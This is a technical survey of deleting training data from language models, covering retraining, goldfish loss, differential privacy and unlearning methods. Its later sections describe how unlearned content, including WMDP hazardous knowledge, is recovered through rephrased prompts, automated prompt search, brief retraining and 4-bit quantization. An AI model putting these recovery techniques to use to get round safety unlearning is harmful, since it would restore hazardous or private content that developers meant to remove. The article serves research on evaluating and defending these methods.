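Repeating the initial training of Gemma 2 27B, an open-weight model that Google released in 2024, would take about $2 \times 10^{24}$ arithmetic operations. This estimate uses a common rule of thumb, which multiplies the number of weights by the number of training tokens and then by six. The model has 27 billion weights, and *VaultGemma* (2025), Google's report on a later model, states that Gemma 2 27B was trained on 13 trillion tokens. A thousand chips that each sustain 400 trillion operations a second would need two months. The developer would then have to repeat the later training and the safety tests. The leading models presumably cost much more to retrain.

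Developers will not retrain a model for each complaint. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) expect companies to collect deletion requests and process them in batches. Someone who just misses a batch has to wait for the next one, and meanwhile the old model can still produce the text unless a filter stops it. Retraining is much easier to justify when the developer is about to train a new model anyway, because leaving out a text adds little expense beyond the search for copies.

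### Deleted text that the model could still complete

A model retrained without a text may still reproduce it. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They gave it the first 25 tokens of every document, and in about 152,000 cases it produced the next 25 exactly. They deleted these 50-token sequences from the data, trained a new model from scratch and repeated the test.

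A model trained after deleting only exact copies still completed about 40% of the sequences. Approximate deletion also removes text that shares a shorter run of tokens with a target. At the strictest setting, where a shared run of five tokens was enough, the new model completed only about 1%. But this deleted around 31% of the training data, or some 10 billion tokens, to remove sequences totaling less than 8 million tokens. Requiring a run of ten tokens deleted only 1.6% of the data but left more sequences that the model could complete.

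The main cause was near-duplicates. Liu and colleagues checked a random selection of the removed sequences that the model still reproduced, and found near-copies of every one in the training data. Many came from templates. For example, a genealogy site has questions about where the Irish McSweeney family came from and what its coat of arms looks like, and the same questions about other surnames. After the McSweeney text is removed, the model can still learn the template from the other pages and take the name from the prompt.

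Generalization explains most of the sequences that models could still produce after the strictest deletion. These tended to be predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals, which a model can continue without having seen that particular example. The researchers found no case in which a model had produced distinctive text without similar text to learn from.

The test behind the 40% figure required the model to reproduce only 25 tokens, half the usual minimum for showing memorization, and much of the text it still reproduced was boilerplate. The figure therefore doesn't mean that the model would still reproduce two in five deleted novels. But some of the text was more meaningful, including famous quotations, which many websites repeat with small differences.

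Software that deletes training text by string matching misses near-copies, just as Copilot's output filter missed reworded code. A model can then learn from several of these imperfect copies and produce the exact original.

Liu and colleagues showed that a model can reproduce a text word for word without having trained on an exact copy. They used short texts that were too recent for the models to have seen, including part of a *New York Times* article. They fine-tuned models only on altered versions of each text, up to 2,000 per text. When they replaced about half the tokens in each version with random ones, even a model with half a billion parameters reproduced the original exactly, because each token was left unchanged in some of the versions. Models usually reproduced the original from versions with random capitalization too, but mostly didn't when the text was cut into 25-token pieces.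 The researchers designed this data to get past a matching test, so the experiment doesn't show how often the same thing happens by accident.

### How much is a near-copy worth?

Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, measured how much near-copies add to memorization. They further trained four models of one to three billion parameters on data containing made-up 100-token passages and altered copies of them. They then used a membership inference attack, which guesses from a model's token probabilities whether a text was in its training data. The easier the guess, the more strongly the model had memorized the passage. They repeated the experiment with exact copies to work out how many exact copies each altered copy was equivalent to.

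| Altered copy | Value in exact copies |
|---|---|
| 10 of the 100 tokens replaced | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| 50 of the 100 tokens replaced | 0.13 to 0.19 |
| One random token inserted between 20-token pieces | 0.83 |
| Paraphrase by another language model | 0.13 to 0.34 |

The last two rows come from only one of the four models, GPT-Neo 1.3B. In that model, a copy with 15 tokens replaced at random was worth 0.43, more than any paraphrase. The replacements damaged the copy's meaning, so shared wording apparently matters more than shared meaning.

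That would help developers, since software finds shared wording more easily than shared meaning, but it may not hold for larger models. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) reports that as models become more capable, documents with the same meaning, such as translations, act increasingly like exact duplicates.

Shilov and colleagues also looked for near-copies in SlimPajama, a 627-billion-token dataset whose builders had already removed near-identical documents. They estimated that a passage appearing about 1,000 times also had about 4,000 near-copies that differed from it by at most 14 edits. Many came from templates, such as Wikipedia articles about French communes. Deleting repeated runs of 50 tokens would still leave about 2,500 near-copies within 20 edits. If each has 0.3 times the effect of an exact copy and the effects add up, together they would have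 the same effect as 750 exact copies. The researchers chose heavily repeated passages, so most text will have far fewer near-copies, but over 700,000 passages in the dataset are repeated at least that often.

### Deleting one secret can expose another

In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when a developer deletes the data a model is most likely to reveal and retrains. Working with models that classify small pictures, they ranked 50,000 training pictures by how easily a membership inference attack could identify them, removed the 5,000 most exposed and trained new models on the rest.

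Before the removal, an attack that wrongly flagged only 0.01% of other pictures recognized 1.5% of the training pictures. Based on the original scores of the remaining 45,000, the share recognized should have fallen to 0.1%, but after retraining it was 0.6%. Some pictures that had been safe were now exposed. The researchers compare this to peeling an onion. They think that once the most unusual pictures are gone, pictures that used to look ordinary become the new outliers. Removing 5,000 random pictures made almost no difference to the attack.

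Borkar and colleagues found a similar effect in language models. They fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, an older model, on Wikipedia text into which they had inserted real email addresses, each appearing once. They prompted it 25,000 times, deleted from the data every address it produced, and fine-tuned the original model again. The new version produced addresses that the first had not. After four rounds, the same prompts produced no more addresses, though other prompts might still have worked. Repeating the fine-tuning without deleting anything exposed fewer new addresses, so chance doesn't explain the result. The newly exposed addresses had been close to memorized from the start.

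Training on similar text can also affect what a model reproduces. The model reproduced some addresses only after later training on text containing similar names. The researchers found 177 of these addresses. When they repeated that stage of training without the overlapping text, the model reproduced only ten of them.

Granting one person's deletion request could therefore expose someone else's address. A filter that blocks anything formatted like an email address would also block that address. The experiments used small models and fine-tuning, so the size of the effect in a large model trained from scratch is uncertain.

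### Skipping tokens with the goldfish loss

Instead of finding the text to delete, a developer can change training so that the model memorizes less of everything. Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!*, proposed doing this by skipping some tokens. The loss is the number that training tries to reduce, and it measures how badly the model predicted each token. The goldfish loss leaves out a fraction of them, typically one in four:

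$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_i G_i \log P(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Here $G_i$ is 0 if the training loss skips token $x_i$ and 1 if it includes it, and $|G|$ is the number of included tokens. The model still reads the skipped tokens as context for later ones but is never trained to predict them. When it starts to reproduce the passage, it has to guess each skipped token, and after a wrong guess its output usually diverges from the original text.

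Suppose a model predicts each memorized token correctly 99.9% of the time. It then has a 77% chance of reproducing 256 tokens without a mistake. If training skips every third token and the model predicts the skipped tokens correctly 95% of the time, that chance drops to 1%.

Training has to skip the same tokens in every copy of a passage, or the model will eventually learn them all. The software therefore decides whether to skip a token by hashing the tokens just before it (usually 13), which gives the same result wherever the same text appears.

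In a deliberately extreme test, Hans and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on the same 100 Wikipedia articles 100 times over. The model memorized 84 of the articles word for word with ordinary training and none with the goldfish loss. The goldfish loss requires more computation, because when it skips one token in four, the model has to process 26.7 billion tokens to learn from 20 billion, a third more than usual. Benchmark scores were about the same as with ordinary training.

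Results from 2025 suggest that the goldfish loss works in larger models and can have smaller drawbacks. Several use ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the original appears in the output in the right order, where 1 is a perfect copy. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025), an 8-billion-parameter model scored above 0.95 on most test passages after seeing them 128 times. With the goldfish loss, scores stayed below 0.4, even though training skipped only 2% of the tokens, and benchmark results did not suffer. *Apertus* (2025) describes open models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, both trained with the goldfish loss. On books planted in the training data, both scored about 0.18, the same as on unrelated books, however often the planted text appeared.

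The method is less effective when it is first applied after a model's original training. *Democratizing AI* (2025) used it to further train existing models with 70 and 405 billion parameters. Exact copying fell to about the level for text not used in the further training, but it rose slightly in the larger model, which had probably learned the skipped tokens from Wikipedia during its original training.

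Hans and colleagues don't guarantee that the goldfish loss prevents copying, and near-copies are its obvious weakness. If two versions of a passage differ just before a token, the model may skip the token in one and learn it in the other. It can then learn to reproduce the passage, as in Liu and colleagues' experiment with randomly replaced tokens. The planted books in *Apertus* were presumably identical copies, which the method handles best, so those results are little evidence of how well it works on text that circulates in many versions. Membership inference also still works, because the model learns from most of every document. The goldfish loss therefore helps a publisher worried about copying more than it helps a patient who doesn't want anyone to know that their record was in the data.

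### Training with a mathematical guarantee

Differential privacy does come with a guarantee. It limits how much any one training example can affect the finished model. Take two datasets, $D$ and $D'$, that differ in one example. A training method $M$ is differentially private if, for every set of possible results $S$,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives more privacy, and $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for failure. To provide this privacy, the software computes each example's change to the weights separately, shrinks any change above a fixed limit and adds random noise to the total. This prevents a rare example from having a large, recognizable effect on the weights.

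In 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model trained this way from the start, with $\varepsilon$ at most 2 and $\delta$ at most $1.1 \times 10^{-10}$. If a model trained without a certain phone number would produce it once in a billion tries, the guarantee means that VaultGemma, trained on one example containing the number, would produce it at most about 7.5 times in a billion. The factor $e^2$ contributes about 7.4 of that, and $\delta$ adds about 0.1.

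Differential privacy's guarantee covers one example, which here means a sequence of 1,024 tokens, and repeated sequences count separately. If a sequence appears several times, the standard calculation multiplies $\varepsilon$ by the number of copies. Google's sampling could include a document up to seven times, which would raise the factor $e^\varepsilon$ from 7.4 to about 1.2 million and leave almost no guarantee. Near-copies weaken the guarantee in the same way. Differential privacy therefore works best after deduplication, and it protects text that appears once, such as a private letter, much better than widely copied text, such as a famous speech.

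In practice, VaultGemma did better than this worst case. Google tested it on about a million training passages, giving it 50 tokens from each and comparing the next 50 it produced with the original. None matched exactly or came within 10% of the original. Every earlier Gemma model had memorized a measurable amount of its training data.

The method lowers the model's quality. *VaultGemma* reports that the model is as useful as ordinary models from about five years earlier. The table compares it with an ordinary Google model of the same size and with GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

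| Test (percent correct) | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy, school science | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a sensible ending | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA, general knowledge | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Some of the gap to Gemma 3 may come from that model's newer design and training. But a large loss in general knowledge makes sense, because many facts appear in only a few documents, and the method limits what a model can learn from each. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) links this kind of privacy to another drawback, hallucination, in which a model invents facts.

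Training also took a great deal of computation. The batch size and number of steps in *VaultGemma* imply that a very small model was trained on about 53 trillion tokens, four times the size of the dataset. Using differential privacy only for fine-tuning, for example on a hospital's records, takes less computation. That protects the records, but anything the model memorized in its original training stays in the weights, and *VaultGemma* warns that calling such a model private can create a false sense of security.

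## Does unlearning delete content or hide it?

Unlearning uses a relatively small amount of further training instead of months of retraining. Afterwards, the model usually stops answering direct questions about the unwanted content. But when researchers compress the model or briefly train it on related material, much of the content tends to come back.

### What would count as deletion?

In *Position*, Yoon, Jun and No set out the formal standard. Suppose a developer trains a model on a dataset $D$ and later has to remove a precisely specified part of it, the forget set $F$. The rest is the retain set $R$. Training involves some randomness, so the same data can produce many slightly different models. The definition therefore compares probability distributions, written $\mathcal{L}$, over all the models that each procedure could produce. Unlearning is exact if

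$$\mathcal{L}\big(\text{Unlearn}(\theta_D, F)\big) = \mathcal{L}(\theta_R)$$

where $\theta_D$ stands for the weights after training on everything and $\theta_R$ for the weights after training on the retain set alone. Nobody could then tell from the model whether the developer had removed $F$ or had never used it. Large models rarely reach this standard, so most researchers allow a tolerance $\tau$:

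$$\text{Dist}\Big(\mathcal{L}\big(\text{Unlearn}(\theta_D, F)\big),\; \mathcal{L}(\theta_R)\Big) \le \tau$$

The distance can compare either the models' weights or their behavior. One common version borrows $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ from differential privacy.

By this standard, an unlearned model should still know a fact from the forget set if the fact also appears in the retain set, because a retrained model would know it. But it should lose any general ability that came from the forget set. Yoon, Jun and No give the example of a company that trains its model on another company's machine-written math solutions without permission. Making the model refuse those problems doesn't remove the math ability it gained from the solutions. If a retrained model would be worse at math, the unlearned model has to be worse too.

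Some researchers argue that most work called unlearning aims at something else, such as blocking a topic whose boundaries no dataset defines. A request to "forget Stephen King", for example, could refer to his life, his novels or the films based on them. These researchers would call such work suppression, editing or alignment.

Common tests of unlearning don't always distinguish deleting content from hiding it. *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668 multiple-choice questions about biological, chemical and computer hazards, and a method does well if the model's score falls. It includes no comparison with a model retrained without the hazardous content. TOFU, which uses invented biographies of 200 fictitious authors, does include a comparison with a retrained model, but some later studies that use TOFU omit it.

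To the objection that nobody will retrain a leading model just to check an unlearning method, Yoon, Jun and No reply that researchers can use a smaller model or an earlier saved version as a stand-in, and that those who don't should claim less. They would accept "unlearning" as an umbrella term if each paper stated which guarantee it meant. That seems fair, because readers otherwise can't tell what a method guarantees.

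### Making the text less likely

Gradient ascent runs ordinary training in reverse on the forget set, by minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{F}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to the text $y$ after the prompt $x$. Nothing in this formula protects the retain set. The logarithm also has no lower limit, so training keeps pushing after the model has stopped producing the text. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, found that the model's general usefulness quickly drops to zero and it starts writing gibberish.

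Developers therefore usually add a second term:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

The retain term is either the ordinary training loss on the retain set or a penalty for departing from the model's original predictions there. A larger $\lambda$ gives the model's behavior on that set more protection.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) changes the forget term instead:

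$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{F}\left[\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)\right], \qquad r = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model's probability, so $r$ starts at 1 and falls as unlearning proceeds. Differentiating the formula shows that NPO takes the same step as gradient ascent, multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$. This multiplier starts at 1 and, with $\beta = 1$, falls to 0.18 once the text is a tenth as likely as before and to 0.02 once it is a hundredth as likely. The updates therefore shrink for text that the model has already stopped producing.

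NPO damages the model more slowly than gradient ascent does, but it still needs a retain term to protect other knowledge. NPO with a retain term was the first method to give reasonable results on TOFU when the model had to forget half the data, while earlier methods performed poorly when it had to forget a tenth.

### Scrambling the signals inside the model

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which the WMDP researchers introduced with their benchmark, works on activations, the numbers that each layer of a model passes to the next. It minimizes

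$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{F}\,\big\lVert h_\theta(x) - c\,u \big\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{R}\,\big\lVert h_\theta(x) - h_{\text{ref}}(x) \big\rVert^2$$

where $h_\theta(x)$ is the activation at a chosen layer and $h_{\text{ref}}(x)$ is what it was before unlearning. The first term pushes the activations for every forget-set text toward the same random vector, $u$, scaled by $c$. Later layers then receive noise. The second term holds the activations for retain-set text where they were.

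*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) describes RMU as highly sensitive to keywords. Once a hazardous term appears in a prompt, the model distorts the activations for everything after it. RMU in effect trains a kind of input filter into the weights. Ren and colleagues classify it as suppression by design. Like a filter, RMU can also over-block. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that unlearning methods can turn forget-set words into triggers, so a harmless question containing one gets a worse answer. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) treats RMU's single random target as needlessly extreme and proposes a method that lets the activations for different texts stay different.

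### Replacing Hogwarts with Mystic Academy

Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, explain why lowering the probability of a novel's text is a clumsy way to make a model forget it. If Harry introduces himself with "my name is", penalizing "Harry" as the next word mostly teaches the model to get introductions wrong. And if the model learns not to name Ron as Harry's best friend, it will name Hermione instead. They wanted the model to answer as if it had never been trained on the books.

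To estimate those answers, they first trained a copy of Llama 2 7B further on the books, which made it even more inclined to mention Harry Potter. Any token whose score rose in that copy probably had something to do with the books, so they marked it down:

$$v_{\text{generic}} = v_{\text{base}} - \alpha\,\max\left(0,\; v_{\text{reinforced}} - v_{\text{base}}\right)$$

Each $v$ is a list of the scores that a model gives to possible next tokens, and they set $\alpha$ to 5. They also had GPT-4 compile about 1,500 distinctive expressions with ordinary replacements, such as "Mystic Academy" for Hogwarts and "Skyball" for Quidditch. They ran the altered text through the original model to get its predictions, and combined both methods to choose a substitute for each token. Finally, they trained the model to give these substitutes in response to the real text.

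The unlearning took about one hour on one graphics processor, compared with 184,000 processor-hours for the original training. A score for familiarity with the books fell from 0.290 to 0.007. The method has no retain term and relies on the substitutes being sensible. This mostly worked, as the model's score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings, fell from 57.7% to about 56%. But when the researchers asked for fictional schools, the model still listed Hogwarts. They published the model and invited others to look for more such traces of the books.

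### Asking the question another way

*Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) tested the Harry Potter model with prompts that summarized the series or told the model that it knew everything about the books. Several approaches recovered information, and changing the format of a question was sometimes enough.

Other methods have the same weakness. Ren and colleagues describe a test on TOFU in which a model, after gradient ascent, gave a made-up answer to the full question but the correct one when the prompt contained only part of the question. According to *Position*, paraphrasing or translating a question is often enough to recover the answer.

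*REBEL* (2026) automates the search with a program that repeatedly varies its prompts and builds on the most successful ones. The program recovered information from models treated with leading unlearning methods, and the usual tests substantially underestimated how much was recoverable. The paper also cites evidence that a model can seem safe when software always picks its most probable answer, yet reveal the content when the software samples several answers.

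These tests can show that content remains in the model, but not that it has been deleted, because an untried prompt might still recover it. Researchers have to change the model itself to get stronger evidence.

### Training on some facts to recover others

The simplest test of whether unlearning deletes content or hides it is to train the unlearned model on the forget set again and see how quickly it recovers. But this teaches the model the answers, so a quick recovery is hard to interpret without a comparison. To avoid this problem, Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, unlearned a set of unrelated facts, retrained the model on four-fifths of them and tested it on the remaining fifth.

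Learning the year of one historical event barely helps a model infer the year of another. If retraining a model on some years after unlearning also restores others, those others must still have been in its weights. Deeb and Roger therefore count a fact as removed only if the weights no longer contain information about it. For example, if unlearning had removed the fact that the World Health Organization dates from 1948, the resulting weights would contain no information about whether the original answer was 1948 or 1949.

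They mainly used Llama 3 8B, with 628 questions for retraining and 157 for testing. They tried three methods: gradient ascent with a retain term, RMU, and training on wrong answers. The material covered dates of events, general academic knowledge and hazardous knowledge from WMDP. To measure what came back, they compared the unlearned model with the original after giving both the same retraining:

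$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after retraining}}$$

For facts from the model's original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method when unlearning lowered the model's accuracy on other questions by no more than 5%. Retraining still brought back most of the dates when Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on the retained material fell to 25%, the level expected from guessing.

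The 88% figure slightly overstates the attack's success, because guessing gets a quarter of four-choice questions right. If the original model scored 70%, for instance, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 62% after the attack. Subtracting 25 points from each score to account for guessing would lower the rate to 81%, which is still far too high for a method that is supposed to delete facts.

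The results were different for invented birthdays, which the researchers had taught the model shortly before unlearning. RMU again mostly failed, but the recovery rate was below 35% for the other two methods. Deeb and Roger suspect that later training changes a model only superficially, so those changes are easier to reverse. TOFU and similar tests also teach the model the content just before removing it, so they may make unlearning look more reliable than it would be for something the model learned in its original training.

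A low recovery rate doesn't prove deletion either. A method might hide each fact differently, so that uncovering some would not uncover the rest. But when Deeb and Roger built a model that hid particular birthdays while giving others, retraining raised its accuracy on the hidden ones from 35% to 83%. The test also needs independent facts, so it can't measure whether a model has lost a skill such as programming.

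How closely the retraining material must relate to the forgotten content varies. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) studied methods related to RMU that steer the activations toward or away from a chosen concept. Retraining on a few samples from the forget set, or a few on related subjects, fully restored the knowledge, but unrelated samples did not. The relation can be loose, since attacks that used biology material also restored knowledge of computer security.

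### Compression can undo it by accident

Retraining takes some effort and usually a motive, but quantization requires neither. People who download open-weight models routinely quantize them, storing each weight with fewer bits so that the model fits on cheaper hardware.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested gradient ascent and NPO, each alone and with two kinds of retain term. They used the MUSE benchmark, which covers BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels. Across the methods with a retain term, models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose. That average rose to 83% after the models were compressed to 4 bits per weight.

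The table gives the results for the novels. The copying columns show how closely the model's continuations matched the books, on a scale from 0 to 100. The last column shows how well the model answered questions about the retain set, a fan encyclopedia.

| Model | Copying at full precision | Copying at 4 bits | Retain-set score at full precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.8 | 85.3 | 66.9 |
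| Retrained without the novels | 14.3 | 13.6 | 74.5 |
| Gradient ascent alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent, with training on the retain set | 0.0 | 17.9 | 44.2 |
| Gradient ascent, staying close to the original predictions | 13.0 | 75.6 | 33.7 |
| NPO alone | 0.0 | 7.0 | 0.0 |
| NPO, with training on the retain set | 0.4 | 66.0 | 58.6 |
| NPO, staying close to the original predictions | 12.4 | 70.9 | 35.1 |

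The retrained model scores 14.3 for copying because any sensible continuation shares some words with the original. A score of 0 is therefore a sign of damage, and the two methods without a retain term scored 0 because they ruined the model. The two models that scored closest to the retrained model at full precision, at 13.0 and 12.4, had the highest copying scores after compression.

Rounding explains why. With $N$ bits, the software rounds each weight to a multiple of

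$$\Delta = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

where the maximum is over a block of weights. If the largest weight is 200, the step is 25 with 4 bits and about 1.6 with 8 bits. Suppose unlearning changes a weight by 2. At 4 bits, the change will alter the rounded value only about 8% of the time, so in most cases the compressed weight is the same as if unlearning had never happened. At 8 bits it always makes a difference, and 8-bit compression indeed brought back very little. Unlearning methods keep their changes small on purpose, to protect the retain set. MUSE, for instance, uses training steps about a thirtieth of the size used to train Llama 3 8B.

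Larger changes to the model survive compression better but do more harm. The researchers tried bigger steps on only the parts of the model most involved in the forgotten text. For gradient ascent with training on the retain set, this cut copying after compression to 4 bits from 17.9 to 0, but it also cut the model's score on factual questions from 6.7 to 0. The other combinations did less damage.

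*Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) repeated the compression test with newer methods. For SimNPO, a later version of NPO, one measure of remembered content rose from 0 to 71 after compression. For RMU, all four measures fell slightly, so compression doesn't undo every method. However, RMU had left more of the content in place before compression, and Deeb and Roger showed that it is vulnerable to retraining.

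### Looking for traces in the activations

Researchers can also look for the content inside the model, for example by training a probe, a small classifier that tries to read the answer from the activations. If the probe succeeds, that is good evidence that the information is there, but if it fails, that is only weak evidence that the information is gone. Deeb and Roger point out that probes perform poorly on RMU models, even though these models still reveal the information when given the right prompt.

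Some of the most detailed work of this kind is on image classifiers rather than language models. In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied classifiers that had unlearned one category, such as birds. They copied the original model's internal signals for that category into the unlearned model, amplified them and checked whether it could recognize birds again. With most of the 12 unlearning methods it could, often more than 80% of the time. A classifier retrained without birds also recovered the ability, because the retraining started from a model already trained on a large general collection of pictures.

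That last result makes the test hard to interpret. If copying in another model's signals restores recognition even in a retrained model, the later layers may still be able to use such signals. However, with one method that wiped and retrained whole layers, recognition stayed at 0% at every layer tested.

Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, used a toy network that compresses 16 inputs into four numbers and then reconstructs them. They trained it to stop reconstructing one input. Resetting a single number in the output layer then raised the network's ability to detect that input from 0.51 to 0.82, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But when they let training change the earlier layer as well, the same reset did not improve detection. This suggests that further training can erase a signal, or at least severely weaken it, if it changes the part of the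 network that produces the signal. Whether this holds in a language model with billions of weights is an open question.

### Are the newest methods harder to reverse?

Unlearning methods have improved a great deal on ordinary tests since 2024. On a version of TOFU, *BLADE* (2026) reports a combined score for forgetting and general quality of 0.97 out of 1, compared with 0.64 for NPO. But both BLADE and its closest rival did worse when the researchers trained the models on the forget set again.

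*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) gave unlearned versions of four models the same amount of retraining. On three of the models, the methods that had looked best before retraining let the most unlearned content return. The most damaged versions often recovered little of it, but only because they could no longer do much at all. Retraining also repaired some of the damage to one model that had collapsed under gradient ascent, raising its score on general questions from 26% to 55%. A low recovery score therefore counts in a method's favor only if the model still works.

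Two papers offer explanations for the easy recovery. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* cites research showing that NPO leaves the weights where a small change in any of several directions restores the content. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) finds that most methods separate forget-set text from other text along the few directions in which activations vary most. Retraining easily reverses those changes. The paper proposes making changes along directions with less variation too, and reports that these largely survive retraining.

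*De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) also reports a method that slowed relearning on TOFU more than gradient ascent, NPO or training the model to answer "I don't know", but less than retraining without the forget set. Any model can learn the forget set if trained on it, so what matters is whether the unlearned model learns it faster than a model that has never seen it.

### Copying the behavior into a fresh model

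The best evidence for an alternative comes from Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They first tested whether training a model to act as if it had never learned something is enough to remove what it learned. They trained a small model, with 100 million weights, on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until the two gave almost identical outputs in both languages. When they taught both models Korean, the originally bilingual model learned it much faster.

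Any definition of unlearning that compares only models' behavior has a serious problem, because two models can respond almost identically to every test and still differ in what they can quickly relearn.

But when a new model with random weights imitated the English-only model, it learned Korean about as slowly as its teacher. The approach also worked with an ordinary unlearned model as the teacher. The researchers suppressed the unwanted ability in one model, then trained a fresh model on its outputs, a process called distillation. The fresh model learns to copy its teacher's behavior without acquiring whatever remains of the unwanted ability in the teacher's weights.

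To save computation, the researchers also tried damaging the unlearned model and then repairing it through distillation:

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

Here $N$ is random noise and $\beta$ sets its strength. With $\alpha = 0$ the model is unchanged, and with $\alpha = \beta = 1$ it starts from random weights. More damage made the ability harder to recover but took longer to repair. At its strongest, the method matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data while using 60% to 80% of the training steps.

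The real saving in computation is probably smaller, because the teacher also has to process the text at each step. By the usual rule of thumb, this adds about a third, which would bring the total to between 80% and 107% of the computation needed for retraining. The clearer advantage is that the developer needs to label only about 0.01% of the training data as wanted or unwanted, instead of searching all of it.

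The results were weaker in a more realistic test, where the researchers tried to remove WMDP's hazardous knowledge from Google's Gemma 2 2B. Distillation made the knowledge harder to recover, but the model's score on general academic questions fell by 4.88%, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off. The researchers think they distilled for too short a time, using an amount of text equal to only 0.015% of the original training data. They did not test the method on a large model, and slow relearning does not prove that a model meets the formal standard. But many developers already distill large models into cheaper ones, so unlearning the content first would add little to their costs.

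## Which does better on the same test, a filter or unlearning?

In *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*, Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024) found that a filter, or even a one-line instruction, can do almost as well as unlearning on tests designed for unlearning, and sometimes better, though it takes less work. They used three benchmarks: a set of Harry Potter questions, TOFU's questions about invented authors, and WMDP's questions about hazardous knowledge.

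### An instruction to forget Harry Potter

Eldan and Russinovich tested their unlearned Llama 2 7B on 300 prompts about the books, and GPT-4 scored how familiar the model seemed with them. Thaker and colleagues gave the same prompts to the original model with an instruction to answer as if it had never known the books. The instruction halved the familiarity score, but unlearning lowered it further after only 20 training steps. Larger models followed the instruction better. With it, Llama 2 13B scored lower than the 7B model did after 20 steps of unlearning, and GPT-4, when tested the same way, scored lowest of all.

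The 7B model sometimes gave an answer after writing that it didn't know it. When a prompt described a potion that lets the drinker look like someone else, the model wrote that it had never heard of such a potion, then named Polyjuice Potion.

The instruction also hardly changed accuracy on two of four unrelated tests, but lowered it from 74.4% to 63.9% on ARC-Easy and from 57.7% to 18.9% on HellaSwag. HellaSwag offers four endings per question, so guessing would score about 25%. Unlearning had lowered the HellaSwag score by only two points. A developer could avoid most of the instruction's damage by adding it only to prompts about the books, but would need an input filter to recognize them.

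### Searching for the names of invented authors

Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) built TOFU by having GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors, then trained models on them. Nothing else in the training data mentions these authors, so researchers know exactly what the model has to forget. The forget set covers 2, 10 or 20 authors, who stand in for private people mentioned in perhaps one Wikipedia article.

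Telling the model to forget the authors didn't change its answers. Thaker and colleagues then tried four output filters. Two used a language model to check whether the answer contained information about any of the listed people, one used a classifier trained on TOFU, and one searched for the authors' names. In each cell below, the first figure is the percentage of forget questions the filter blocked, and the second is the percentage of other questions the system answered correctly.

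| Output filter | 2 authors | 10 authors | 20 authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 95.0 / 99.8 | 97.5 / 99.6 | 92.2 / 99.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 82.5 / 75.3 | 99.5 / 9.9 | 92.5 / 21.2 |
| Trained classifier | 97 / 99 | 99 / 99 | 97 / 93 |
| Name search | 100 / 100 | 94 / 100 | 92 / 100 |

In a follow-up, *Position: LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) ran the name search on the question as well as the answer. This blocked at least 99.7% of forget questions in all three versions. The search missed one question, which gave only the author's last name.

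TOFU is unusually easy for a filter that matches names. Maini and colleagues told GPT-4 to put the author's full name in every question, whereas real users write "her second novel" or misspell the name. Real people also share names, so a filter can affect the wrong person, as happened when ChatGPT blocked the name "David Mayer". GPT-4 did well as a filter without relying on exact names, but it had also written the authors' biographies. Thaker and colleagues point out that a hospital might not be able to send patient records to an outside model for checking.

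They also didn't grade unlearning methods by the same two percentages. Maini and colleagues had graded their four methods against a model trained without the forget set, and all four did poorly.

### Hazardous questions with one-letter answers

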